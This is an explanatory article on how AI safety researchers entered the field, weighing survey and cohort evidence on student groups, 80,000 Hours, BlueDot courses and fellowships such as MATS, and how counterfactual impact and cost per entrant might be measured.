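# How AI safety researchers entered the field: evidence from surveys, courses and student groups

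## The routes into AI safety work and how they are measured

AI safety is research, policy and supporting work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. People in the field include engineers who test models for dangerous behaviour, analysts who work on regulation, and staff who run organisations, courses and events. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives free career advice, estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand in 2025.

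Many AI safety researchers came through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the best ways of doing good, across causes such as global poverty, animal welfare and AI risk. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at the field's largest funder, writes that among people now doing impactful work, far more of those who arrived before 2023 came through EA than through AI safety directly. Bergal thinks it is now more common for newcomers to come to AI safety directly.

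### The programmes and their funder

Capacity building is work that brings people into a field or prepares them for it. For an undergraduate, it often starts with a student group. The main activity of these groups is an introductory reading group, which is a course of weekly discussions. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports effective altruism (EA) groups at universities, lists these courses among a group's core activities, along with one-on-one conversations with the most interested members and help getting to EA conferences. AI safety groups also run reading groups and retreats.

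Advisers at 80,000 Hours talk with people individually about their career options and introduce them to others already doing the work. Online courses, such as BlueDot Impact's, reach thousands of people. Research fellowships are selective and usually come later. At MATS, one of the largest, each fellow carries out a research project with an experienced mentor, and a research manager meets most fellows every week to help with strategy and clear obstacles (MATS, *Summer 2025*). That summer's cohort had 98 scholars and 57 mentors (MATS 2025). Student groups often call their reading groups "fellowships" too, so someone who "did a fellowship" may have spent a few evenings discussing papers or a whole summer doing supervised research.

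Conferences, workshops and retreats are another route. Bergal speculates, from anecdotes, that they lead people who had followed AI safety online with detachment to seriously consider changing careers. Some people also enter the field through books, blogs and videos, which don't require enrolment.

Much of the money for these routes comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it made its first AI safety grants in 2015 and names Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, as its founding partner. It also funds work on malaria, farm animals and housing, among other causes. Bergal's capacity-building team gave more than $150 million in 2025, and its grantees include MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours, CEA and many university groups. Open Philanthropy also ran the 2020 and 2023 surveys of how people entered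 the field, so it was asking about programmes it had funded.

### EA first or AI safety first

EA-first outreach introduces people to EA in general, and some of them may choose AI safety later. AI-first outreach recruits people to AI safety without asking them to take up EA. Jessica McCurdy's *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be?* (2023), written for student organisers, treats these as the ends of a continuum. McCurdy describes EA as the question of how to use our resources to do the most good, and AI safety is one answer a student might reach.

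The choice matters to organisers because they have little time and the two jobs call for somewhat different people. An AI safety organiser probably needs to know the technical subject well enough to hold the attention of graduate students and professors. McCurdy thought that because EA groups also produce AI safety people, an excellent EA group might well produce more of them than a mediocre AI safety group. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had run an EA group at Stanford and then helped to set up an AI safety group at MIT, argued that same month in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023) that building AI safety groups was generally the better use of effort for someone able to do either well. Jeyapragasan admitted, though, that the groups were too young for anyone to be confident that early signs would turn into long-term results.

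Jeyapragasan assumes that reducing existential risk from AI is probably the most effective way to do good. Readers who doubt this may want to keep that in mind in what follows. An EA group may regard a member who goes to work on malaria as a success, but a count of AI safety careers would not include that member.

Funders dividing money between EA and AI safety university groups need some estimate of what each kind produces. Open Philanthropy handed the funding of EA groups to CEA, and later that of most AI safety groups to Kairos, which trains and supports their organisers. Kairos has since raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years' work, and the number of organisers it supports has grown from 15 a semester to more than 100 (Kairos, 2026). Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, found AI safety groups at only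 37 of the top 100 US universities, so there is room for more.

### Two careers

Bergal's post includes nine accounts of how people came to work in or around AI safety. EA is part of at least five of them, including that of Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind.

At 14, Nanda read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long online fan fiction by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which led him to EA and the discussion site LessWrong. At 17 or 18, he went to ESPR, a summer programme where he picked up ideas about ambition and clear thinking and got to know people in the community. At Cambridge, he made friends in the EA group. He still expected to go into finance and considered AI safety "kind of weird and vague".

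In the second year of his degree he had a call with 80,000 Hours. He came away thinking that he had been too perfectionist, and that he could learn about the field before being sure he wanted to spend his life in it. The adviser also put him in touch with researchers, some of whom he already knew but had never thought to ask. In 2020 he nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but chose a year of AI safety internships instead. He then took a job at Anthropic, and he says his staying in the field was "pretty overdetermined" from then on.

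80,000 Hours' profile of Nanda agrees on the main points. It adds that he was sceptical of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, but came to think AI risk was pressing enough to work on for the sake of people alive today. The profile ends by offering readers free advice, so it is not impartial evidence of the call's value.

Adam Kaufman does not mention EA in his account of how he entered the field. He had believed from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening if anyone built it, but assumed that nobody would in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined a reading group run by the university's AI safety group, and made most of his close friends there. As language models improved, the problem came to seem urgent to him. At a retreat he met Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He then applied to MATS, spent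 the fellowship at Redwood, took time off from his degree and stayed on as an employee. Without the Harvard group, he says, he would probably have been "more depressed and confused about what I should do". Nanda now helps others enter the field, and told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he mentors people mainly through MATS.

These accounts are good illustrations, but they are poor evidence of what usually happens. Bergal chose people whose work already looked valuable, and calls the accounts "to some extent cherry-picked". Two of the nine people work at Coefficient Giving. Nanda's account is in his own words, but Kaufman's is a summary by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, followed by quotations from Kaufman. More systematic interviews also have selection problems. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, which draws on conversations with eleven researchers, warns that they are not a random sample and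 that survivorship bias may affect what they say. Such interviews leave out people who read the same fan fiction and joined the same groups but went into other fields, such as finance.

### Two ways of counting

A funder can measure how well student groups work in two ways. One is a retrospective survey, in which the funder asks people already in the field what led them there and calculates the share of respondents who came through a student group. Open Philanthropy's surveys of 2020 and 2023 are of this type. The other is a cohort follow-up, in which the funder finds out what everyone who joined a group was doing a few years later. This gives a conversion rate, the share of participants who later work in AI safety. BlueDot used this method for its 2022 alignment course.

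Both figures count people who joined a group and later entered the field. One divides that count by the number of people surveyed in the field, and the other by the number who joined the group. The two figures can rank groups in opposite orders. In an invented example, an EA group has 1,000 members, 25 of whom become AI safety researchers, and an AI safety group has 100 members, 10 of whom do. Nobody belongs to both groups, and these 35 people are the whole field.

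| Invented figures | EA group | AI safety group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 100 |
| Members who become researchers | 25 | 10 |
| Share of the field (retrospective survey) | 71% | 29% |
| Conversion rate (cohort follow-up) | 2.5% | 10% |

A funder would back the EA group based on the survey alone, since it supplied 25 researchers against the AI safety group's 10, but would back the AI safety group based on the follow-up alone, since its members were four times as likely to enter the field. Both sets of figures are correct, but neither includes costs. If reaching the EA group's 1,000 members cost the same as reaching the AI safety group's 100, the EA group would cost less per researcher despite its low conversion rate.

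*AI safety university groups*, from about 2022, reported a similar imbalance, with more than 80 EA university groups around the world and only 16 for AI safety. Because EA groups were older and five times as numerous, they would account for a large share of the influences reported in any survey of people who had entered the field by then, even if each AI safety group was just as productive. Chin and Rodskog cite the 2023 survey, in which university groups were the most common influence, as a reason to found AI safety groups. But according to Bergal, that survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when most of the groups open to students were EA groups. The finding is therefore better evidence for student groups in general than for AI safety groups in particular.

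Each method also has its own weakness. A survey of people in the field misses anyone a programme discouraged from joining it. 80,000 Hours thinks it rare for one bad impression to drive someone away for good, but concedes that such people are hard to survey. A follow-up needs a list of participants, so it cannot measure the influence of writing, such as fan fiction read by teenagers, because nobody keeps a list of readers. Separate follow-ups can also count the same person more than once. ESPR, the Cambridge EA group and 80,000 Hours could each correctly report Nanda as an alumnus who went into AI safety, and adding their totals would count him three times.

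### Who would have come anyway

Funders most want to know how many people a programme added to the field. A counterfactual entrant is someone who works in AI safety and would not have done so without the programme. Survey shares and conversion rates don't measure the number of counterfactual entrants, which can reverse any ranking based on them. For the invented groups above, if 5 of the EA group's 25 researchers and 9 of the AI safety group's 10 would have entered the field anyway, the EA group added 20 people and the AI safety group added 1. If instead 20 of the 25 and 1 of the 10 would have entered anyway, the EA group added 5 and the AI safety group added 9.

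Either pattern is plausible. Students who join an AI safety group may already be worried about AI, as Kaufman was, and some would have entered the field without the group. But EA groups also attract people who are already heading towards the field, since Nanda had been reading LessWrong for years before he joined one.

In practice, programmes estimate this number from indirect signs or assume it. Kairos used an AI agent to search through its past participants, checked the results by hand, and found about 80 people in full-time roles at AI safety organisations. It attributes a large fraction of these careers mainly to its own work, based on surveys taken before and after its programmes and on the fact that many of the people had dealt with no other AI safety programme. That is reasonable, but someone who has dealt with only one programme might have found another a year later without it.

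The 80,000 Hours guide reports that of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot has reached, nearly 1,000 now have full-time AI safety roles. It estimates that if the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot deserves credit for nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and at 5% the total would be about 50. Nearly 1,000 alumni is also close to the same guide's estimate of the entire field in 2025, so the two counts probably define an AI safety job differently.

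Asking people directly helps a little. Kaufman called the Harvard group "probably fairly counterfactual" for him, and a conversation with Shlegeris at the retreat "probably counterfactual". Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that he would probably have reached the field regardless, but that a career grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. A strict count of counterfactual entrants would exclude Hazell and so miss this benefit. All of these answers are guesses about what would have happened otherwise. Firmer evidence would need a comparison group, such as equally promising applicants whom a programme turned away by lottery.

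## What Open Philanthropy's surveys of 2020 and 2023 found

Open Philanthropy ran its first survey between September and November 2020 to help it decide which programmes to fund. Eli Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* (2021) that the funder wanted to learn which efforts had drawn people into longtermist work and helped them do more good there. Rose, who worked on Open Philanthropy's grants, designed the survey with Claire Zabel, who led its grantmaking for EA community-building. The funder ran a similar survey in 2023, and Bergal published some of the results in 2026. In both surveys, student groups and 80,000 Hours ranked at or near the top when respondents listed the main influences on their careers in their own words.

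### Who answered in 2020

Open Philanthropy asked well-connected people in fields such as technical AI safety, biosecurity and EA community-building to recommend respondents. These advisers looked for people who did longtermist work, or were interested in it, and whose careers seemed likely to do a lot of good. As a guide, an adviser should have been willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop the person from being magically barred from the field. The advisers should also have first noticed the person, or come to think more highly of them, since mid-2017. Candidates had to be familiar enough with EA or related ideas, or close enough to someone in the community, that detailed personal questions about these things wouldn't seem strange. A few respondents did not meet all these criteria.

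Of the 242 people invited, 217 (about 90%) replied. That is a very high rate for a questionnaire that Rose guessed took about three hours, and paying each respondent $200 probably helped. So few people declined that their absence can't have changed the results much.

The choice of whom to invite matters far more, because a machine learning researcher who had become worried about AI through their own work and knew nobody in EA had little chance of an invitation. The 2020 survey therefore cannot show what share of AI safety researchers entered the field through EA. Its respondents were more engaged with EA than even those who took Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, an open survey with about ten times as many participants.

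Many respondents did not work on AI. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) sorted them by the work they seemed likely to do in the medium term. Three categories covered AI: technical work, policy, and other AI work, including forecasting. Others covered general policy, research on global priorities, and efforts to build the EA and rationalist communities. (Rationalists are people interested in clearer reasoning, many of whom gather around LessWrong.) The "unsure" category was large, partly because many respondents were young. The published results on influences mostly pool all these people. Community builders probably had more reason than engineers to credit an EA group, so the pooled figures may overstate how much such groups influenced AI safety researchers.

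Open Philanthropy also gave each respondent a weight, its best guess at the altruistic value of their career. One person with a weight of 100 counted as much as two people with weights of 50. One adviser proposed weights for all 217 people, others changed those they disagreed with, and Rose averaged the results. Most weights were below 100, but a few were much larger. People who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights because they'd had more time to do impressive things.

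Rose stresses that the weights were guesses and that the team would already set some of them differently. Leaving out roughly the bottom 30% of respondents did not change the main results much. Still, a weighted figure shows what helped the people Open Philanthropy thought most valuable, so its usefulness depends on how good that judgement was.

### How Rose and Zabel measured influence

Respondents first wrote down anything since the age of 11 that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar background and ability. They then picked the four most important factors. Later, they rated 34 named influences in or near EA, including organisations, pieces of writing, online forums and local groups. From these, they picked the three that had helped them most. Rose calculated four measures from the answers.

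| Measure | What respondents did | What Rose calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | Picked four factors from their own free-text answers | An item's share of all 867 listings |
| Mentions | Wrote freely about what had mattered to them | The share of respondents who mentioned an item |
| Impact points | Rated each of the 34 influences | An influence's share of all points |
| Top influences | Picked the three most helpful influences | An influence's share of all these picks |

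Open Philanthropy gave an influence 10 impact points for each answer of "helped me a lot", 3 for "helped" and 1 for "slightly helped". The matching answers for hindrance counted as −10, −3 and −1. Respondents could choose "helped me a lot" for at most three influences and "hindered a lot" for at most three. If someone gave one influence several ratings, Rose averaged them, so a person who ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped" contributed (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 point.

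If *r*₁ is the first respondent's rating of an influence, *w*₁ is that respondent's weight, and so on for all *n* respondents, then the influence's totals are:

Unweighted points = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ

Weighted points = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

An influence's share is its total divided by the total for all influences. Suppose that a respondent with a weight of 100 rates a book "helped" and a student group "slightly helped", while a respondent with a weight of 10 does the reverse. The book and the group get 4 points each without weights, but 310 and 130 with them. The AI company OpenAI likewise did much better once Rose applied the weights. Its employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had helped them.

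On this scale, one person a group helped a lot counts as much as ten people it helped slightly. The numbers are a convention, and Rose grants that others might choose different ones.

Prompting made a large difference to the rankings. Local EA groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours on the two weighted measures based on free text, but fourth or seventh on the two based on the list of 34. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents saw its name on the list, and thirteenth or fifteenth when they did not. Rose suggests mostly ignoring its rank, because respondents were not anonymous to Open Philanthropy and some may have been crediting it for grants to other organisations on the list.

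Rose also examined the answers of 50 respondents and found that about 20% had contradicted themselves. They had named one of the 34 influences among the top four factors in their lives, but their top three influences left it out and included another that had not made their top four. Rose distrusts the prompted answers more by default, since people asked whether an organisation helped them may instead say whether they like it. But a list can also remind people of real help they had forgotten, and Rose recommends giving the four measures about equal weight. For judging student groups, the free-text answers seem the better guide, because people had to think of the group without prompting.

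### What the 2020 respondents credited

About 45–50% of the 867 top-factor listings had to do with EA or adjacent ideas and communities. The rest included a supportive family, medical school and a generally altruistic outlook. This is a share of listings, so the share of respondents influenced by EA could be higher. If every respondent had named two EA-related factors and two others, the figure would be 50% even though EA had influenced every respondent.

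Open Philanthropy also defined "EA-adjacent" very broadly, to include longtermism, work on global catastrophic risks and much rationalist writing. Someone who came to AI safety by reading LessWrong or Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and had no interest in EA itself, would still have counted towards the 45–50%. At least 13 of the 217 respondents had come across two such clusters of ideas separately, often EA and either rationality or Bostrom's work. The 45–50% figure therefore can't be used to compare EA-first with AI-first outreach.

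Among the 34 influences, respondents named EA groups as a top factor far more often than anything else. Seven influences did well on most of the measures:

- 80,000 Hours
- CEA, mainly for its conferences
- local and university EA groups
- the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford
- the writings of Bostrom
- the writings of Yudkowsky
- the writings of the philosopher Peter Singer

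Organisations together received 60–70% of the credit, writing 20–30%, and groups and forums 10–20%. Groups led the list but belonged to the smallest category because the credit for organisations was spread over many names. When Rose included conversations with particular people and counted only top factors, those conversations received about 30% of the credit and organisations about 40%.

The best of the 34 efforts earned about 40 times as many impact points as the worst, and none earned more than 10% of the total. Open Philanthropy had thought a wider spread plausible, with a few efforts more than 100 times as influential as the rest. The impact points don't adjust for what each programme cost or how many people it reached.

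### The concentration in a few universities

Respondents mentioned 66 different groups, nearly all of them EA groups at a university or in a city. A small number were about a single topic, such as an AI safety reading group. Open Philanthropy calculated how the groups' impact points were divided among them:

| Groups | Share of all groups' points | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
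| Groups at the 15 top-ranked universities | 56% | 61% |
| Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

Quality may not be the only reason respondents credited the groups at these four universities. The groups were also unusually old, while some at other leading universities had started only in 2016 or later. Oxford was also home to the Future of Humanity Institute, so a student there could meet professional researchers whether or not the EA group was any good. And a fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. Some said that running the group drew them further into EA, which is a real benefit but one that only a few members of any group can have.

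The MIT figures are another reason for caution, because many students there seem to have reached longtermist work without much help from a group at MIT. Rose found that 7% of respondents had been undergraduates at MIT, compared with 8% for each of Oxford and Cambridge, which have nearly three times as many undergraduates. An MIT undergraduate was therefore about twice as likely to be in the survey as an Oxford or Cambridge one. Yet the groups at all the top-15 universities outside the leading four together earned only 12% of the groups' points, or 8% with weights.

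Rose takes the uneven distribution as a sign that there might be room for much more impact at places like MIT and Princeton. That may be right, since a better group might have found more such people or helped them sooner. But universities like these may also steadily produce people who would enter the field anyway, and the older groups may have got credit for some of them. Neither survey compared students at similar universities with and without an active group, which would help to settle this.

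### First contact with EA ideas

The median respondent first heard of EA or adjacent ideas at 20, and the median year was 2015. About 27% had heard of them by 18. The most common first source was a friend, partner or relative. A personal contact played some part in 79 of the 217 cases (36%), but Open Philanthropy found no individual who had introduced more than two respondents. Others first heard of the ideas through the 80,000 Hours website, Singer's work, a philosophy class or the blog *Wait But Why*, which had explained superintelligence to a wide audience.

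Rethink Priorities' open survey found broadly similar results, with personal contact again ranked first. The clearest exception was podcasts, which had introduced about 7% of its respondents but only 2% of Open Philanthropy's. Rose says this is because many people came in through podcasts around 2020, too late for advisers to have noticed them.

Respondents typically took two to four years to go from first hearing of the ideas to attracting an adviser's attention, and this delay affects everything else in the survey. Rose thinks most of the influences they reported dated from 2015 to 2018. Student groups devoted to AI safety were rare then, so their near-absence from the 2020 results is not evidence against them.

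Respondents also said they would have liked to hear of these ideas at age 16, on average. Many wished they had known before choosing what to study. Open Philanthropy notes that they may have wanted to seem to have always been sympathetic, or may have remembered their younger selves as more like their present ones. Rose still found the answers a meaningful point in favour of reaching out to high schools. However, they are weak evidence on their own, because everyone who answered had ended up liking the ideas.

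### The 2023 survey

The 2023 respondents included staff at AI companies and at technical, policy and capacity-building organisations, along with promising people early in their careers. Like those in 2020, they listed the four most important influences on their careers without seeing a list. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives the answers of 329 people, which Bergal sorted by hand into categories. These were some of them:

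| Influence | Respondents who listed it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

The percentages are shares of people, whereas the 2020 figures for top factors were shares of listings. If all 329 people had listed four influences, there would have been 1,316 listings, and the 82 for university groups would have been about 6% of them. Comparing the 25% of people who listed university groups with the 2020 percentages could easily make groups seem to have become several times as important.

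The order of influences can be compared across the two surveys. University groups and 80,000 Hours led the free-text answers in 2023, as local groups and 80,000 Hours had in 2020, although the later survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. This agreement across different periods makes it less likely that the groups' high rank in 2020 was a fluke. It is weaker evidence than if someone else had run one of the surveys, because Open Philanthropy found the respondents both times and could have repeated the same bias.

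Bergal says the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through capacity-building organisations. That could easily inflate the figures, because someone whose name came from a programme's alumni list is more likely than most people in the field to have been influenced by that programme. Respondents also knew who was running the survey, which may have brought the funder's grantees to mind. Bergal's team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data.

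The row for university groups combines EA groups with AI safety groups, so the 25% cannot be divided between them. Most of the other common answers had some connection with EA, including 80,000 Hours, the conferences, and the writing of Singer and Will MacAskill, one of EA's founders. Programmes specifically about AI safety ranked much lower, but MATS's figure was low mainly because the programme was new. Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS, took part in its pilot and began helping to lead it only in late 2022, so few of its alumni can have been established in the field by 2023.

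Counting people also gives each of them equal weight. Marius Hobbhahn did MATS in early 2023, where he developed a research agenda and found the first staff for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. "Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", Hobbhahn told Bergal. In a table like this one, MATS's effect on him would count as one listing, the same as a reading group that someone had only found useful.

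### The people missing from both surveys

Rose says a big limitation of the 2020 data is that they are mainly about success stories. Bergal's respondents, too, were people already doing valuable work or fairly likely to do it. In 2020, negative ratings made up less than 10% of the points for nearly every influence, but one would expect that from people who had stayed. Even among them, organisations and writing associated with the rationalist community drew more negative reactions on average than the other influences.

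Readers outside Open Philanthropy can check only part of the 2020 analysis. Rose published just the ten highest scorers on each measure, fearing that a full ranking would damage low-scoring organisations more than the evidence justified. Rose also withheld other results to protect respondents' privacy. The team offered to discuss sharing more with people who needed it for their work.

Rose still thought the data worth using, because the people Open Philanthropy wanted to study were so rare that 217 of them made up a substantial fraction of all there were. Each also seemed likely to do a great deal of good, so Rose thought it worth knowing if even five said that something had meaningfully affected them. Open Philanthropy treated the results as one kind of evidence among several when it made grants, which seems sensible.

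In 2023, 60% of respondents named among their top four influences at least one programme or organisation that the capacity-building team was funding. Bergal takes this and the individual accounts as evidence for a stronger conclusion, that deliberate efforts can reliably change careers. The result is impressive in one way, since respondents could name a partner or their own curiosity instead, and many did. But the team was funding so many of the ways into the field that most newcomers would have met one of its grantees, whether or not they needed that grantee's help. The 2020 survey asked respondents whether something else could have had a similar effect on them, but none of Rose's four measures uses their answers.

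## What participants in courses and AI safety student groups did next

BlueDot's follow-up of its 2022 course on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) started with everyone who had been offered a place. Unlike Open Philanthropy's surveys, it therefore also covers people who went on to do something else. Dewi Erwan, now BlueDot's chief executive, and Jamie Bernardi ran the course while they worked at EA Cambridge, so it was AI-first outreach by an EA organisation.

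### BlueDot's 2022 alignment course

The course had 450 applicants and offered places to 342. BlueDot Impact estimates that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety at the time, and that 123 were working on it more or less full time by 2024. It reports the 2024 share as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.

BlueDot staff used application forms to work out each participant's starting point. The forms asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. Two years later, staff searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and sent alumni a survey. BlueDot doesn't say how many replied or what it counted as AI safety work. Staff probably missed some people who put little about themselves online. They may also have counted borderline jobs generously, since they were judging their own course.

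In 2022 the organisers often didn't know who was attending or doing the readings, so the 36% is a share of people who received an offer, some of whom may have dropped out after a week or two. The share among people who finished the course could well be higher. But the course probably had very little influence on any of the 123 who dropped out early, and BlueDot can't tell how many did.

Excluding the original 18, 105 of the 123 were new entrants, and BlueDot grouped them by what they had written when they applied. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career because they had other plans or no plans. Staff compared those plans with what the 20 had done since, read their survey answers, and concluded that most would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 already wanted to work in AI safety and had a rough idea of how to get there. BlueDot says the course helped them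 find good roles sooner and do better in them.

This is more careful than claiming all 105, but the number who entered the field because of the course could still be above or below 20, since an application form is weak evidence of what someone would have done without it. Applicants to an alignment course have a reason to overstate their interest in an alignment career, so some of the 85 may have been only mildly interested and might have lost interest without the course. Some of the 20 might have found another way in over the next two years, because the field was growing.

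### What each new entrant cost

BlueDot puts the cost at roughly £440 a student, or about £150,000 for 342 students. Dividing that total by the number of entrants gives two quite different prices:

| Who counts as a result of the course | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| All new entrants | 105 | about £1,430 |
| Counterfactual entrants, by BlueDot's estimate | 20 | about £7,500 |

The £7,500 figure assumes that the course deserves credit for all 20 entrants. BlueDot says this in its conclusion, but in its main text it credits the course with "most of the 20". If the right number is 15, each counterfactual entrant cost about £10,000. The £7,500 also leaves out the value of getting the 85 into useful work a few months earlier, if the course did that.

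Neither price includes what other programmes spent on the same people. A MATS fellow in summer 2026 received a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and meals. Training a graduate who needed both the course and a fellowship to become a researcher would have cost far more than £7,500.

Still, the course looks cheap even on pessimistic assumptions. If only 5 people entered the field because of it, it cost about £30,000 per person, which is less than half a year's pay for many jobs in the field. The case for the course mostly depends on whether the number of people who entered because of it was closer to 5 or to zero.

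### The missing comparison group

Of the 342 people BlueDot made offers to, 324 were not yet working on AI safety, and 105 of those (32%) later were. BlueDot has not reported what the roughly 108 applicants without offers did next, which might have given some idea of how many people would have entered the field anyway. If 20% of the rejected applicants had entered the field, and the same rate applied to the 324, about 65 of them would have entered without the course, and the course would have added about 40 people. At 30%, it would have added only about 8.

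Comparing participants with rejected applicants would probably have overstated the course's effect in one respect, because the organisers presumably turned away weaker or less committed applicants, who were less likely to enter the field with or without the course. But some rejected applicants may have taken a later course or a similar one elsewhere, which would have made the effect look smaller than it was.

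Other programmes have the same gap as BlueDot. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined 17 programmes and found that none had published results for a comparison group of any kind. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing the later careers of applicants who scored just above a programme's cut-off with those of applicants who scored just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. Scores are too imprecise to distinguish between applicants this close to the cut-off, so the two groups should be about equally promising. Programmes already have the scores, and anyone can look up most of the careers online. But few applicants fall near any one cut-off, so several programmes would probably have to pool their data.

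Some organisers objected in the comments that this method would measure the wrong people. One, from the training programme ML4Good, said that its courses exist mostly for the best three of 15 participants, who may do more good than the other 12 combined, and that studying near-misses would reveal nothing about those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to reach the field without help. Both points seem right. A funder could use the method to decide whether to pay for more places, which is often the decision they face, but not whether the programme should exist.

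Bernardi, who had helped run the 2022 course, doubted that a course's effect could be measured, writing in 2024 that people take a course because the topic already interests them, "so you'll never know the counterfactual". The 2023 survey suggests a modest effect, since only 2% of respondents listed the online course among their top four influences, although many of its graduates were then too new to the field to appear.

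### BlueDot's later figures

BlueDot Impact has now trained more than 10,000 people and raised $71 million, according to its *About us* page. It advertises on its home page that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course, but does not define an impactful role or say which graduates it counted.

The 25% can't safely be compared with the 36% from 2022. BlueDot also teaches biosecurity, so some of the roles may be unrelated to AI. 80,000 Hours counted nearly 1,000 alumni in AI safety roles among the first 7,000 or so, which is about 14%. If the share were 25% of all 10,000 alumni, there would be 2,500 in such roles. The 25% may cover only recent graduates, or it may be based on a much looser definition of success.

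Even the number of graduates is uncertain. BlueDot Impact wrote in its report on 2023 that over 2,000 people had graduated from its AI safety courses since 2022. The current version of its history lists 400 participants for 2022 and 900 for 2023, a total of 1,300. BlueDot now offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people leaving their jobs to enter the field. These grants may be worth the money, but any future estimate of the cost per entrant should include them.

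### Student groups at Georgia Tech, British Columbia and Harvard

BlueDot estimated in the same report that more than 100 local groups were using its curricula to run their own courses. The AI safety group at Georgia Tech based its introductory reading group on one of these curricula. In 2024–25 the reading group received over 160 applications and ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students, who met for ninety minutes a week. The organisers estimated that over 90% of the safety group's organisers and engaged members had taken the reading group, but that fewer than 20% of its participants became engaged members.

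At that rate, at most about 25 of the 100 to 130 students stayed involved. Nearly all the engaged members would mention the reading group in an interview, so someone who interviewed only them could easily conclude that it worked on most people who tried it. Engaged members are also still students, who may or may not go on to work in the field.

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative reports placing more than 15 members in AI safety roles in 2025–26, which it calls an "outlier year". The roles include both paid fellowships and full-time jobs, but the group doesn't say how many of each. Its list of destinations includes MATS, Meta's alignment team, the Georgia House of Representatives and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Grants and SPAR, a programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors, are also listed, but the group doesn't say whether they count towards the total. One organiser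 did the Astra research fellowship and then became chief of staff at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Astra and METR are both on the list, so one person may account for both entries. The total is not comparable with BlueDot's 123, who were all working more or less full time.

The 15 members the group placed also can't be used to calculate a conversion rate. The group accepted about 170 people into its reading groups that year, but some of the 15 had probably joined earlier, and many of the 170 had not yet had time to find a placement. About half of those who started a technical reading group dropped out before the end.

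Almost everyone in the group who has completed a competitive fellowship, or is likely to work in AI safety long term, showed interest early on. The organisers take this as a reason to spend their limited time on a few very motivated people. It is also a reason to doubt that the group persuaded many students who weren't already interested. Its attempts to train people in larger numbers went badly. Only 2 of the roughly 40 participants in a self-study programme on technical skills still work with the group, which has since dropped the programme.

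At the University of British Columbia, Lucy and Josh started an AI safety group in their final undergraduate year. Of the more than 50 people who took part in its programmes, they know of about seven who now work in AI safety, and they guess that the group played a part in at least some of those careers. That is not a bad result for a first year, but Josh had expected more, believing that students gave their careers so little thought that good arguments about AI risk would change many of their plans.

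The founders tested this by asking members of their technical reading group how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. After the first session 22 people answered, and after the seventh 16 did. The two sets of answers differed little. The survey was anonymous, so the founders could not see whether anyone had changed their mind. If the less interested students had left, average agreement would have risen without the group persuading anyone, so the small difference is rather discouraging. However, seven weeks is short compared with the years that most respondents to the 2020 survey had needed.

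The group helped its founders, who describe organising as their way into AI safety. Lucy did a research fellowship in London during the second semester, and both were moving on to work in the field. They recommend organising to people early in their careers, but warn that it "doesn't reliably change students' career plans".

No similar count appears to be public for the groups at Harvard or MIT. The evidence for Harvard is mainly individual stories, though they are unusually strong. Three of the nine people in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, including Adam Kaufman, credit AI safety circles there. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, says students in the Harvard group noticed him and kept pushing him to apply for things, which made him much more likely to attend a technical bootcamp. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, arrived at university already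 believing that human-level AI was coming, but did not know that anyone was working on the problem. The group seems to have helped both men more through contacts and encouragement than through persuasion. A survey of students' intentions would miss most of that, because someone like Nadeau might give the same answer before and after joining.

### Kairos and the handover of 2025

Most groups like these now get their support from Kairos's Pathfinder programme. Kairos took over Open Philanthropy's funding of AI safety groups in 2025, and Pathfinder combined that money with mentoring from experienced organisers. Each group received $500 at first, then more according to a budget. Pathfinder accepts only groups focused on AI safety or policy.

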